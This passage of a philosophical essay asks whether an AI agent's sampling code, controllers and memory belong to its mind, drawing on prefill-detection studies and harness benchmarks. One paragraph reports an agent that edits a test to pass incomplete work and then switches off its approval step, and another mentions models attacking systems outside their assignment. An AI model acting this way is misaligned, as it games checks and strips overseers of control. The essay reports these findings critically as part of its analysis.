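In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He filled in the model's answer himself with a random word such as "bread", a technique called prefilling. He then asked whether the model had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. The models typically called it an accident.

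A model could reach this verdict by rereading the conversation and working out that "bread" was an unlikely answer. To test whether the model also used a record of what it had been about to say, Lindsey added the pattern associated with "bread" to its internal activity while it was reading the sentence, before the word appeared in its turn. Claude Opus 4.1 then accepted the word as intended more often, and made up a reason for having said it.

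Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for the prefilled word made the model less likely to disown it, but only within a certain range of the network's layers, and most strongly just past the middle. He used the pattern for an unrelated word as a control. Adding the right pattern after the prefill, while the model was reading the question about it, had no similar effect. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in many other models. Lindsey stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable, and that the models may notice prefills partly because they were trained to resist them.

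This is evidence that the network disowns some words and checks them against an earlier internal state. But the check appeared only when someone asked. It also depends on how likely the word was, and the sampling code could draw a word as unlikely as some prefills. A network might therefore disown a word sampled from its own scores and accept an inserted word that it would probably have chosen anyway. Lindsey inserted random words, so the experiment didn't test either possibility.

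G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found signs of a reaction that doesn't depend on being asked. They gave an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, an open request such as "Think of a food", then prefilled the start of its answer with "Haggis is". The model continued from the prefill, but it was less certain over the rest of the answer, spreading its probabilities over more possible next tokens than when the request had been about haggis. The same happened in all eight subject areas they tried.

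They also asked the model to report whether its answer had been prefilled, and found that the report relied on a comparison between the text and an intention stored while the model read the request. When they replaced the stored data from the open request with data from the request about haggis, the model stopped reporting the prefill. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell below 0.01 in four of the five areas tested and to 0.16 in the fifth. The replacement worked even just before the verdict, so the model seems to make this comparison only when it gives the verdict. The comparison used different internal signals from those that track how surprising each token is. G. and Lindsey used simple prompts and older models, and didn't test agents, whose contexts mix the network's own words with large amounts of text from tools.

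### Disowning text and resisting it

A model can identify a text as not its own and still follow it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured the two behaviors separately in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as indie games versus blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. Then they inserted text arguing for one option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. They recorded whether the model returned to its usual preference and whether, in reply to a follow-up question, it identified the text as its own.

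When the inserted text went against its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned it in 9 to 35 per cent of cases, depending on where the text was. It never disowned text that it had really produced. In a large share of cases, its verdict about the text and its behaviour came apart:

| Place of the insertion | Disowned the text but followed it | Resisted the text but claimed it as its own |
|---|---|---|
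| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

These results bear on different conditions. Whether the model follows the text is relevant to automatic endorsement, and whether the text is its own is closer to past endorsement. A model that follows text it disowns is like Otto acting on an entry in someone else's handwriting. If the model claims the text as its own but resists it, it is like Otto reading an entry he takes to be his and going to a different address.

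Models resisted inserted text mainly when it argued against their preference, but an unfamiliar style did more to make them disown it. So they may resist because the preference is strong rather than because they suspect the source. The wording of the question also affected detection. With the most helpful prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95 per cent of the insertions in its reasoning, but warning models about possible prefills led to more false alarms.

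Results on longer transcripts were less consistent. Some models were more likely to claim a software repair as their own if it had succeeded, but Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful repairs. In one set of transcripts, hidden formatting tags revealed which text came from another model. When Wang and colleagues replaced a turn in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue, the models almost never remarked on it unprompted, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

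The network therefore often doesn't automatically endorse inserted text, even if its output doesn't mention the text. Ordinary sampling more plausibly meets the condition. The text that Opus 4.5 never disowned in the preference test had all passed through sampling code, and most sampled tokens are ones the network scored highly. This is evidence that the network accepts the results of line 6 as its own, but not that it endorses the temperature or the random draw, neither of which is in its input.

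### Endorsement by construction

Khan and Lipizzi propose meeting the endorsement condition without relying on the network's attitude. They say their loop guard, which searches a store before an investigation and blocks repeats, "satisfies endorsement by construction". The code always acts on the answer, so they attribute endorsement to the loop rather than the store.

There is a good case that this condition is met. The store's result has content, since it is either true or false that the agent has already investigated an incident. The guard acts on that result without a second check, just as Inga normally doesn't review her memory of an address before setting out. The condition requires automatic acceptance rather than deliberation, so if the subject is the whole running system, it's hard to see what more could be required.

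But if this is enough, the condition becomes very easy to meet. Line 8 uses the token from line 6 without checking it, and a thermostat uses its thermometer's reading in the same way. Almost any program in which one line uses another's result would qualify, so endorsement would no longer separate a trusted memory from any other working part. Otto can also withdraw his trust in his notebook, whereas nothing in the agent can override the guard during a run.

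Inga herself endorses what she sees, and she can doubt it, even though, as a defender could reply, her visual system can't reject the signals from her eyes. In the agent, the network is the part best placed to express doubt, but the guard can act without passing it the store's answer. If the network is the subject, it can't endorse the answer in those cases, because it never receives it.

A loop controller could instead pass the answer to the network as a message that the incident looks like a duplicate, and leave the response to the network. This would be closer to Otto's situation but less dependable, because the network might ignore the message, as the agents studied by Xu and colleagues ignored most of the relevant notes they received. Building the response into the code makes it reliable because the network can't reject the answer.

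Khan and Lipizzi's recall experiment also suggests that they conflate endorsement with consultation. They say the endorsement condition fails for the agents that saved a traveller's requirements, because those agents searched the store only once and missed some entries. But in all 20 runs without the duplicate filter, the final answer contained exactly the requirements that the search had returned. The agents accepted everything they retrieved, and failed only because they retrieved too little. They had instructions to repeat every item, so their acceptance may reflect obedience rather than trust.

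### A reply of "saved"

The duplicate filter is a harder case for endorsement by construction, because the code and the network receive different information. When the filter discards a new entry as a duplicate, the tool still returns "saved" to the network.

The filter accepts and acts on the store's result that a similar entry exists, so by Khan and Lipizzi's reasoning it endorses that result by construction. The network receives only the word "saved". If it accepts anything, it accepts that the tool has stored its note, which is false for this entry. If the subject is the whole system, one part acts on the information that the entry is a duplicate, while another has received the message that it was saved.

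This mismatch did little harm because the requirement was usually already in the store in different words, so "saved" was true in a loose sense. Similarly, if Otto asked a friend to write down an address and the friend said "done" after seeing it was already in the notebook, Otto could still rely on finding it there. But if the filter had wrongly treated a new requirement as a duplicate, the network would have received the same reply, and nothing would have revealed the error until a search failed to return the requirement.

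The experimenters had guarded against this by checking the earlier logs, where requirements on different subjects never scored above 0.496 for similarity. The filter discarded an entry only at 0.70 or more. "Saved" was therefore safe to accept because people had done the checking before the runs began. Otto's entries were also endorsed in the past, but by Otto himself.

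## Two-way coupling

For Clark and Chalmers, coupling rather than trust ties the Tetris player to the rotate button. In a coupled system, the person and the outside thing act on each other, every component plays an active causal role, and the components jointly govern behaviour in the way cognition usually does. They add that if we remove the outside component, the system's competence will drop, "just as it would if we removed part of its brain". This drop is a consequence of the coupling rather than a further condition, so it can serve as a test for coupling.

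Clark and Chalmers call a component "active" when it makes a difference here and now. They contrast this with an older idea from the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge, that the outside world affects what people's words and thoughts are about. If the lakes on a distant twin of Earth held a different liquid that looked like water, a woman there would mean something different by "water" but behave exactly like her double on Earth. In a coupled system, changing the outside component can completely alter behaviour while the person stays the same. The test-repair agent's temperature is active in this sense, because lowering it from 1 to 0.5 changed the result of the same draw from "run" to "edit".

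### Pendulums on a wall

A stricter notion comes from Clark, in *Supersizing the Mind* (2008). He speaks of continuous reciprocal causation when two systems continuously and simultaneously affect each other, as dancing partners do, or the members of a jazz group who are improvising. His simplest example is two pendulums that hang close together on one wall. Each sends vibrations along the wall, and over time they come to swing in step. The equation for each pendulum contains a term for the current state of the other. Written in discrete steps, with $x$ and $y$ for the two states:

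$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = g(y_t, x_t)$$

The two are coupled in the technical sense if $f$ depends on $y$ and $g$ depends on $x$, so each needs a state that the other can change.

Earlier writers had treated this kind of feedback as sufficient for extended cognition. Palermos (2013), in *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension*, treats it as necessary too, which rules out shopping lists and directory services, because people use them without any mutual interaction. Markič (2017), in *Extended Cognition*, quotes his two reasons for treating coupled things as a single system: properties that arise from the interaction belong to the whole rather than to either part, and dense feedback makes it impossible to separate the inputs and outputs that pass between the parts. She accepts the criterion but finds it hard to meet. Otto might meet it if he used his notebook as continuously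 as people use their memories, though real cases probably need much faster feedback.

Others argue that in systems of this kind, causing something and being part of it are not always distinct. In *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension*, Kirchhoff (2017) calls continuous reciprocal causation a form of "constitutive causality", and *Diachronic Constitution* treats constitution as a process that takes time. These arguments matter for an AI agent only if its components are coupled.

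Palermos's point about inputs and outputs doesn't fit the test-repair agent. A programmer can log every list of scores, every draw and every token, and then rerun the network or the sampling code alone. Clark wouldn't consider this separability a decisive objection. He thinks information-processing systems get much of their flexibility from parts that can quickly separate and recombine, and that a large share of the brain's machinery only routes information between such parts.

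### One token round the loop

In turn 3, the sampling code receives the network's scores, and the draw of 0.80 selects "run". Line 7 adds the word to the reply, the stop conditions in lines 8 and 9 are not met, and line 5 calls the network again with a text that is one token longer. Because the reply now begins with "run", the network gives high scores to commands. If the draw had selected "edit", it would have given high scores to file names.

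In the fourteen-line sketch, every call sends the whole text to the network. While a network processes a token, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. In real systems, the serving software caches some of these, so the next call has to process only the newest token and can look up the stored activations for earlier ones. Some of the network's earlier state therefore persists between calls. Gertler and colleagues distinguish this internal state from the state of the task, which the harness carries from one call to the next.

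Anyone with the tokens and the weights can recompute the cache, so it adds no information to them. Deleting it delays the next token but, apart from rounding errors, doesn't change the model's scores for the possible next tokens. Within a reply, therefore, the chosen token is the only new information that one call passes to the next.

### At most 16.6 bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a network's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000$, or 16.6 bits, and it carries that much only when all the tokens are equally likely. In the worked sampling step there were three candidates with unequal chances, and the average is much lower:

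$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i = 0.67 \times 0.59 + 0.24 \times 2.03 + 0.09 \times 3.47 \approx 1.2 \text{ bits}$$

The draw adds these 1.2 bits for someone who already has the scores. The figure falls to 0.64 bits at temperature 0.5 and to zero with greedy choice, which involves no draw. Even at the upper limit, the 200 tokens of the whole run carry only about 3,300 bits, roughly the storage size of 400 characters of plain text.

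The model sends far more data to the sampling code than it gets back. A list of 100,000 scores takes up 1.6 million bits if each score takes 16, although much of that is redundant. The sampling code uses the list once and passes on a single token.

The philosopher John Haugeland would have called this narrow return channel an interface. He thought components meet at an interface when their interactions are well defined, reliable and fairly simple, and he argued that people interact too richly with their surroundings for any interface to separate mind from world. Clark doesn't think an interface has to be narrow. Computers in a fast grid exchange enormous amounts of data but are still separate machines, because an engineer can unplug one and plug in another. Line 6 is also an interface by this standard, since a programmer can swap the sampling code without retraining the network. But Clark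 says the brain itself contains many interfaces, so an interface needn't be the edge of a mind.

### What the network is coupled with

The network and the sampling code are coupled in the looser sense of 1998, because the scores affect which token line 6 returns and that token affects the next scores. They are not coupled in the technical sense, because line 6 has no state for the network to change. Its temperature is 1 both before and after the draw. The random number generator does have a state, which advances with every draw, but the scores don't affect how it advances.

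The pendulums suggest a better description. They are coupled with each other through the wall, which only carries the vibrations. Similarly, line 6 carries the effect of the network's state at one token to its state at the next. The comparison is imperfect, since the pendulums push on each other while a later state of the network can't affect an earlier one. A random draw also adds about 1.2 bits of its own here. With greedy choice, line 6 adds nothing and is very like the wall.

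A defender of the sampling code has a good reply, which is that the network's weights don't change during a run either. Let $N$ be the network, $P$ the sampling code, $c$ the text so far, $s$ the scores, $r$ the random number and $k$ the token:

$$s_t = N(c_t), \qquad k_t = P(s_t, r_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = c_t \text{ followed by } k_t$$

$N$ and $P$ are both fixed functions, and only the text changes in response to them. If $P$ can't be coupled because it has no state that can change, the same seems true of $N$, and then no part of the agent is coupled with any other.

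The network has a state, stored in its cache, which affects the text and which the text affects in turn. Its activations change from token to token, and the stored ones have effects. When G. and Lindsey replaced the data stored from one request with data from another, the model stopped reporting that its answer had been prefilled. Line 6 leaves only the token, whereas the network also leaves activations that later steps use. This difference is smaller than it looks, because the same text always produces the same cache, but it still matters here.

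On this description, the network is coupled with its own later states through the text, and a fixed sampler is part of the link. Line 6 can still belong to the coupled system even though it has no changing state, because the button in Tetris has none either. Each press changes the shape's orientation, which leads the player to press again or stop. The agent's context corresponds to the shape, and the code that changes the context, in lines 6, 7, 10, 12 and 13, corresponds to the button. If the button belongs to the coupled system, so does line 6, but line 6 can't be the network's partner on its own.

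Some sampling code does keep a state. Suppose the programmer adds a rule that subtracts 1 from a word's score for each earlier use. After two turns that began with "run", the score of "run" on turn 3 falls from 1 to −1, and its probability at temperature 1 drops from 0.24 to 0.04, below that of "finish". The network's past output has changed the sampler, which in turn affects what the network receives next, so the two are coupled even in the technical sense.

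Timing is a smaller obstacle. Line 6 has to wait for line 5, so the steps are not simultaneous. But a strict requirement of simultaneity would exclude any program that runs one line at a time, even a simulation of the two pendulums. It seems fairer to ask whether the steps are short compared with the behaviour they produce. By that measure the agent does much better than Otto, since its inner loop runs once per token.

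### Counters, plans and hard limits

Loop controllers differ in how much the network can change them. The count in line 2 goes up regardless of what the network writes, whereas Gemini CLI's count of identical tool requests depends on what the network requests. The table lists the main cases.

| Component | Influence from the network | Influence on the network | State that the network's output can change |
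|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sampling code (line 6) | Scores set the odds | Supplies the next token | None |
| Sampler that penalises repeats | Scores and earlier words | Supplies the next token | Counts of words used |
| Context-building code (7, 10, 13) | Receives every token | Supplies the whole input | The text |
| Turn limit (2) | None on the count | Ends the calls | None |
| Spending limit (14) | Longer replies cost more | Ends the calls | Running total |
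| Repetition check | Identical requests raise the count | Ends the calls | Count of repeats |
| Controller with a plan | Results lead it to revise the plan | Sets the next task | The plan |

The spending limit and the repetition check both affect the network and are affected by it, but they create no feedback loop, because each acts on the network only once, by ending the run. The budget tracker that Liu and colleagues tested does create one, because it writes the count into the context on every round. The network can then search less, which changes the next count and therefore the next message.

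The influence between an agent and a component can also be mostly one-way, even when the component keeps plenty of state. In the trip-planning experiment, agents saved as many as 17 items to their store but searched it only once, a pattern Khan and Lipizzi call "full availability, thin coupling".

An agent that can edit its own harness is at the other extreme. If the limit of 20 were stored in a file that the agent could edit, the network's output could change it to 200. Gertler and colleagues use the term "progressive envelope degradation" for a pattern in which an agent first edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool permission to write files, and finally switches off the approval step for that tool. Each change on its own may not reveal the full loss of control. Engineers therefore have reason to prevent the closest coupling between a network and its code.

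### The removal test

Applied literally, the removal test is too blunt for a short program, because deleting any one of several lines reduces competence to zero. Without line 5 there is nothing to sample, without line 6 there are no tokens, and without line 12 no command runs. Brain damage usually takes away some abilities and leaves others, so Clark and Chalmers's comparison with the brain suggests a test that can also measure partial losses.

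We learn more by changing a part than by deleting it. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance that the agent quits on turn 3 from 0.09 to 0.02, so we can calculate how much its competence depends on that setting. Deleting the cap of 20 turns makes no difference to a five-turn run. In a longer run, deleting it may help the agent finish, though the run would cost more. A limit can therefore fail the removal test while doing what the programmer wanted.

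The test also works in only one direction, because researchers intervene on the component and look for a change in the behaviour. Kirchhoff discusses a two-way version, mutual manipulability, in which they also intervene on the behaviour and look for a change in the component. If the agent gets a different bug to repair, the context changes, but line 6 keeps the same settings even though it runs on different scores.

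### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

A recent result of this kind comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for the same model with two harnesses. Its best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. These two scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, but there is a gap between the harnesses at every setting.

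| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one call to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and compacts long conversations. The higher scores cost less, at $17,332 against $26,098 for maximum effort.

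OpenAI had examined the same difference two months earlier with a previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. This is a developer's explanation of its own model's low score, and it doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. But OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so it is plausible that they do badly without it.

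Retained reasoning probably doesn't fully explain the gap for Astra. With effort set to "none", Astra should have little private reasoning to preserve, yet the gap was still 61.5 points. How a harness handles a long history also seems to matter.

Both changes affect the context, the part of the system most clearly coupled with the network, and not how the code picks a token or when it stops. Most of what the Standard harness withholds is the network's own earlier output, so the low scores resemble amnesia more than the loss of a tool. They show that Astra depends heavily on access to its past reasoning and observations, and on the controller to provide that access.

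How much the score depends on one component also varies with the others. Changing the effort level moved the score by as much as 45 points under the Standard harness, but by about 3 under the Provider Adapter. Someone who tested only the Provider Adapter would conclude that reasoning effort hardly matters. A large drop also doesn't show whether the missing component was part of the thinking, since switching off the power would lower the score even more.

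### From SWE-agent to single controllers

SWE-agent, published in 2024, was an early demonstration that the software around a network affects what it can do. Zhu and Cai (2026) recount in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that SWE-agent's developers gave a language model commands and feedback designed for models rather than people, to help it find, edit and test code. It solved 12.5 per cent of the bugs in SWE-bench at the first attempt. That score is long out of date, but Zhu and Cai think we can still infer that a benchmark result can't be attributed to the weights alone if a redesigned interface changes it.

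Later comparisons found bigger differences. Gertler and colleagues cite one in which GPT-4o solved 21.5 per cent of a set of hard tasks with a harness built for those tasks and 6.7 per cent with AutoGPT. In another, a package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. Harnesses affect a model's behaviour as well as its competence. OpenAI found in preliminary tests that a model's tendency to attack systems outside its assignment could fall more than a hundredfold with a production harness and system prompt. These comparisons, like others of whole harnesses, change tools and prompts along with the orchestration code.

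Some studies from 2026 isolate the controller better. *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (2026) tests a controller that decides after each round of experiments what to try next. With the same budget, its average error on a forecasting task was 0.4172 when it could use the results of all earlier rounds and 0.4299 when it couldn't. Access to those results therefore reduced the error by about 3 per cent without extra experiments. However, this controller is a language model, so the comparison provides little evidence about ordinary code.

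*LoopArena* (2026) compares language models as controllers that assign work to a separate worker. Their success on full tasks ranged from 24.17 to 36.25 per cent, so at least one of these adaptive controllers did worse than a fixed policy, which reached 31.25 per cent. GPT-5.5 was the most successful controller but also used the most worker turns, so some of its advantage may come from the additional work.

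The rule for accepting a stop also has measurable effects. *CANDID* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer and often declare success too early. When the model proposes to stop, the code samples several candidate actions. A majority vote among them overrode only 5.53 per cent of the proposed stops and barely helped. Requiring all of them to agree on stopping overrode 49.93 per cent, cut false successes from about 241 to 172, and raised accuracy from 26.06 to 30.60 per cent, although more runs then hit the step limit.

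Unanimity among draws indicates how confident the network is. Suppose the code takes four independent draws and stops the agent only if all four are "finish". If the network gives "finish" a probability of 0.9, the agent stops 66 per cent of the time, but at 0.5 it stops only 6 per cent. A single token can't convey that difference, so this stop condition responds to much more of the network's output than line 11 does, and accuracy depends on it.

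A controller can respond closely to the network without improving the result. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) compared versions of an agent that ran the same loop and differed only in the controller. The controllers received the last five commands and their results, counts of failures and repetitions, the money spent and their own earlier choices, and could add messages asking the agent to verify its work. On 21 tasks, with 63 attempts per version, they raised the cost without improving success over a version that never consulted a controller. With so few tasks, the study could easily have missed a small benefit. Still, removing these controllers did no detectable harm, even though they kept a state that the network changed and influenced the network in return. The agent can't produce any text without the fixed sampling code, which keeps no such state.

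## The objection that coupling is not constitution

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa would deny that close coupling between a loop controller and a network makes the controller part of the agent's thinking. Coupling is a causal relation, whereas constitution means being part of what a process consists of. Adams and Aizawa call the inference from coupling to constitution the coupling-constitution fallacy.

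### The pencil and the mathematician

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, begin with a joke. Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Clark's answer, according to them, is "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." Spelled out, their objection has five steps:

1. Defenders of the extended mind point to a thinker's coupling with an outside thing. Otto always has his notebook, uses it often and trusts it.
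2. They conclude that the thing is part of the thinker's cognitive apparatus, or that what happens in it is part of the thinking.
3. But one thing can be coupled to another without being part of it. A nerve makes a muscle contract by releasing a chemical where the two meet. The nerve isn't part of the muscle, and the release isn't part of the contraction.
4. So something other than coupling must make a process cognitive. Adams and Aizawa say it is the nature of the process.
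5. Defenders therefore owe us a mark of the cognitive, a property that separates cognitive processes from all others. It doesn't help to say that a process is cognitive when it is coupled to a cognitive agent, because we would then need to know what makes an agent cognitive.

Step 3 is hard to dispute. But an invalid argument can have a true conclusion, so the objection doesn't show that thinking never extends into tools. Adams and Aizawa hold that it could but in fact doesn't. *The bounds of cognition* (Adams and Aizawa, 2001) illustrates the possibility by comparing thinking with digestion. Some spiders inject enzymes into their prey and suck out the result, so part of their digestion happens outside their bodies. If a process in a tool were as similar to thinking as this external digestion is to ordinary digestion, Adams and Aizawa would accept it as cognitive.

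They also accept the parity principle, which they take to say only that being inside the head isn't what makes a process cognitive. Their objection therefore doesn't apply to the earlier argument for counting a rule that weighs evidence as part of the agent's mind, because that argument depends on what the rule does. It does apply to any argument based on coupling or the removal test, such as an argument that the harness does some of the thinking because GPT-6 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness.

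### Two steps that need a reason

The fallacy has two forms. Adams and Aizawa's *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head* describes the simpler one, in which someone concludes that a process is part of a cognitive process because the two are causally connected. A thermostat shows why this inference fails. Its metal strip expands and contracts with the room's temperature and switches the air conditioner on and off, but the strip's expansion doesn't spread into the room or the air conditioner.

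Adams and Aizawa take one example from Clark's description of writing an academic paper. The brain works with notes, drafts and software in a long series of loops, and Clark concludes that the intelligent process itself runs through brain, body and world. Adams and Aizawa agree that the brain and the tools produced the paper together, but they reject his conclusion. A bowling ball and an alley also knock down the pins together, but the ball's spinning doesn't extend into the alley.

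The other form starts from the claim that a whole system is cognitive. Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the nervous system, the body and the environment constantly influence one another, so the true cognitive system includes all three. Even if he was right, it wouldn't follow that every process in each part is cognitive, just as the processes in Otto's liver aren't cognitive even though the liver is part of him.

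For an AI agent, the step a defender needs depends on the subject of extension. If the subject is the network, the defender has to show that code coupled to the network's processing is part of that processing. If it is the whole running system, the defender has to show that code that is part of a cognitive system is itself cognitive. If it is the network and its sampling code, the defender needs the second step for line 6 and the first for the stop conditions and the loop controller.

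| Part | Step from coupling | Step from membership | Reason a defender would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling code | It turns the network's scores into the network's next input, so picking is part of the network's processing | It belongs to an agent that thinks, so picking is thinking | Picking among weighted options is a cognitive kind of process |
| Stop conditions | They change how long the network runs, so they are part of its deliberation | They belong to an agent that deliberates, so stopping is deliberating | The particular rule weighs evidence or does something similar |
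| Loop controller | It supplies the network's input, so it is part of the network's processing | It belongs to an agent that remembers, so keeping the record is remembering | A growing record that guides later steps is a kind of memory |

The reasons in the last column would support the defender's case without any appeal to coupling. They are claims about what the code does, as the parity principle requires. The fixed token limit shows how much the case depends on these reasons. It is as firmly connected to the network as the evidence rule and belongs to the same agent, but a defender has no similar reason to count it as part of the agent's mind.

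### The Library Theorem

In *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited*, Aizawa (2010) argues that people widely recognise the simplest coupling arguments as fallacious, but that advocates of extended cognition still underestimate how common these arguments are. One recent argument about AI agents starts from a mathematical proof.

Mainen (2026), in *The Library Theorem*, considers an agent that has to find an item in a store too large for its context. The store has $N$ pages, and the agent can read one at a time. If it knows nothing about where anything is, it must read this many pages on average:

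$$\frac{N+1}{2}$$

Now suppose the store has an index in the form of a tree, in which every index page points to $b$ others. The agent needs at most this many reads:

$$\lceil \log_b N \rceil + 1$$

With 1,000 pages and ten entries on each index page, finding a page takes about 500 reads without the index and at most 4 with it. The advantage grows over a long task because an agent that saves its intermediate results has more to search at every step.

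Mainen tested this on GPT-4o-mini with random numbers paired with four-letter strings, ten pairs to a page. In a store of 500 pairs, the model read a median of 21 data pages without an index and 1 with one. When Mainen scrambled the index so that its entries pointed to the wrong pages, accuracy fell to 58 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for an agent with no index, so the model was clearly using the index. A newer model, GPT-5.4, could search sorted pages efficiently without an index, but it still read 5 pages, compared with 1 when it had an index.

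Mainen moves from the theorem to a claim about minds. He writes that a network with an indexed file system is "not a transformer with a tool but a different ..." (a transformer is the type of network that language models use). He adds that the external memory partly constitutes the system's capacity to reason.

The theorem doesn't support this step. It counts page reads, and it would also hold for a clerk with a card catalogue or for a program that nobody credits with thought. The clerk finds documents faster with the catalogue, but that doesn't show that the catalogue is part of the clerk's mind. The experiment with the scrambled index shows that the store influences the agent, which a defender of the embedded view would expect too. Khan and Lipizzi, who also measured the benefits of fast memory, accepted that speed couldn't settle the question.

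Mainen also argues from parity that the file system does what a larger context window would do. This argument avoids the fallacy because it concerns function. But Mainen still needs a reason to count the context window as part of the thinking rather than as material for the network to think about. Even then, a critic such as Rupert could point out that the agent has to look things up in the file system page by page, while a larger window would give the network everything at once.

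One of Mainen's findings makes the claim about minds harder to apply. When the pages held encyclopedia facts that GPT-4o-mini already knew, the model often made up answers instead of following a two-level index. With 200 entries, it got 27 per cent right, and 22 of the 30 attempts used their entire budget of 100,000 tokens. Mainen concludes that language models should build indexes but ordinary code should follow them, because understanding the content interferes with following an index. On his view, this code would belong to the cognitive system, but Adams and Aizawa would probably see it as a device chosen because it doesn't think about what it finds.

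### "Practical cognitive boundary" and "causal system"

According to its introduction, the review *Externalization in LLM Agents* takes from extended-mind theory the engineering insight that where designers put the boundary between agent and environment affects performance, without committing to the theory's "stronger ontological claims". Its claim that a harness sets an agent's "practical cognitive boundary" therefore need not be an inference of the same kind, although it sounds like one.

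On that understanding, the boundary is a limit on what the agent can know, remember and do. A harness can set such a limit without being part of the agent's mind, just as a library's opening hours limit what a student can read. The review's example of a shopping list also fits the embedded view. The list replaces the hard task of recalling the items with the easier one of recognising them on paper, without enlarging the shopper's memory.

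The review goes further when it describes an agent's "operative intelligence" as spread across the weights, memory stores, tools, monitoring systems and runtime constraints, such as step limits and cost ceilings. This is a reasonable description if it means only that the whole system behaves intelligently and that these are its parts. But if it means that a cost ceiling does some of the thinking, the review is inferring that a component is cognitive from the fact that it belongs to the system, and its evidence about reliability doesn't justify that inference.

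Zhu and Cai are more careful. One of their headings calls the harness "part of the causal system", and comparisons in which only the interface changes are enough to support that. Elsewhere they say that agency is a property of the configured system, which they write as

$$S = (M, H, E, U)$$

where $M$ is the model, $H$ the harness, $E$ the environment and $U$ the user or institution that delegates the task. This goes beyond causation, but a property of the whole needn't belong to each part. The formula itself shows why it would be a mistake to treat these parts as parts of a mind. The environment might be a bank's records, and the user is somebody else altogether. Zhu and Cai want to know what to test and whom to hold responsible, and for that purpose it makes sense to include both.

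### Clark's neuron

Clark answers the pencil joke with one of his own in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*. Why did a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex think there was a spiral pattern? Because it was coupled to the monkey. Clark agrees that this is absurd, but he blames the idea that a neuron could think, not the appeal to coupling. A single neuron doesn't think, and neither does a whole lobe of the brain. He claims that the right kind of coupling makes a pencil or notebook part of a cognitive system, not that it makes the object cognitive by itself.

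This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses line 6 as "only arithmetic". A single multiplication inside the network is only arithmetic too. If the network thinks, it does so through billions of operations that don't think individually, so we can't exclude the sampling code just because it doesn't think on its own.

But the reply doesn't give a reason to include the code either, since the cells of the brain's blood vessels, like neurons, don't think on their own. We count neurons as part of the machinery of thought because of what they contribute, so a defender of line 6 still has to say what that line contributes.

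Clark accepts that not every coupling makes something part of a mind. The conditions of availability and trust concern the notebook's role in guiding Otto, so his and Chalmers's original argument was better than the joke suggests. A turn limit that the network can't see plays no such role.

He also replies that even if we found something whose nature made it suitable to be part of a cognitive process, we would still have to say which thinker it belonged to, and he sees no way to do that without coupling. For example, a company may run one network for thousands of agents, with a single copy of the sampling code serving them all. If a particular draw belongs to the agent repairing the shop's test and not to another agent, that is because the draw used that agent's scores and added a word to that agent's reply. Coupling can therefore settle which thinker a process belongs to, even if it can't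 settle whether the process is cognitive.

### Is it a fallacy at all?

The philosopher Anthony Chemero argued in 2009 that the inference fails only when the coupling is linear. When an agent and its environment interact nonlinearly, he said, they form an inseparable system that we can describe only through variables for the whole. *Chemero's reply to the C-C Fallacy* (2010), a blog post by Aizawa, distinguishes the claim that cognitive systems extend from the claim that cognitive processes do. On this view, an inseparable system might be a cognitive system without being cognitive throughout.

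Chemero's argument wouldn't show that the sampling code is part of the agent's mind anyway. It requires an inseparable system, and a programmer can rerun each of the agent's steps on its own. Line 6 is nonlinear in the ordinary sense, but that doesn't make the steps inseparable. In the worked example, raising the score of "edit" from 2 to 3 adds 0.18 to its probability, and raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.09.

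Ross and Ladyman (2012), in *The alleged coupling-constitution fallacy and the mature sciences*, doubt that mature sciences use the distinction between coupling and constitution at all. The spider is a possible counterexample. Biologists can say that digestion happens inside the prey because the same chemical breakdown takes place there, not because the spider is coupled to its meal. However, to say this they may need only the chemistry and its location, not a separate relation called constitution. Engineers also seem to manage without one. They could learn everything about how the agent repaired the test from a complete log of scores, draws and tokens, and wouldn't then need to find out which steps constituted its thinking. If Ross and Ladyman are right, though, the defender of extension also loses something, because science could no longer answer whether line 6 is part of the agent's thinking.

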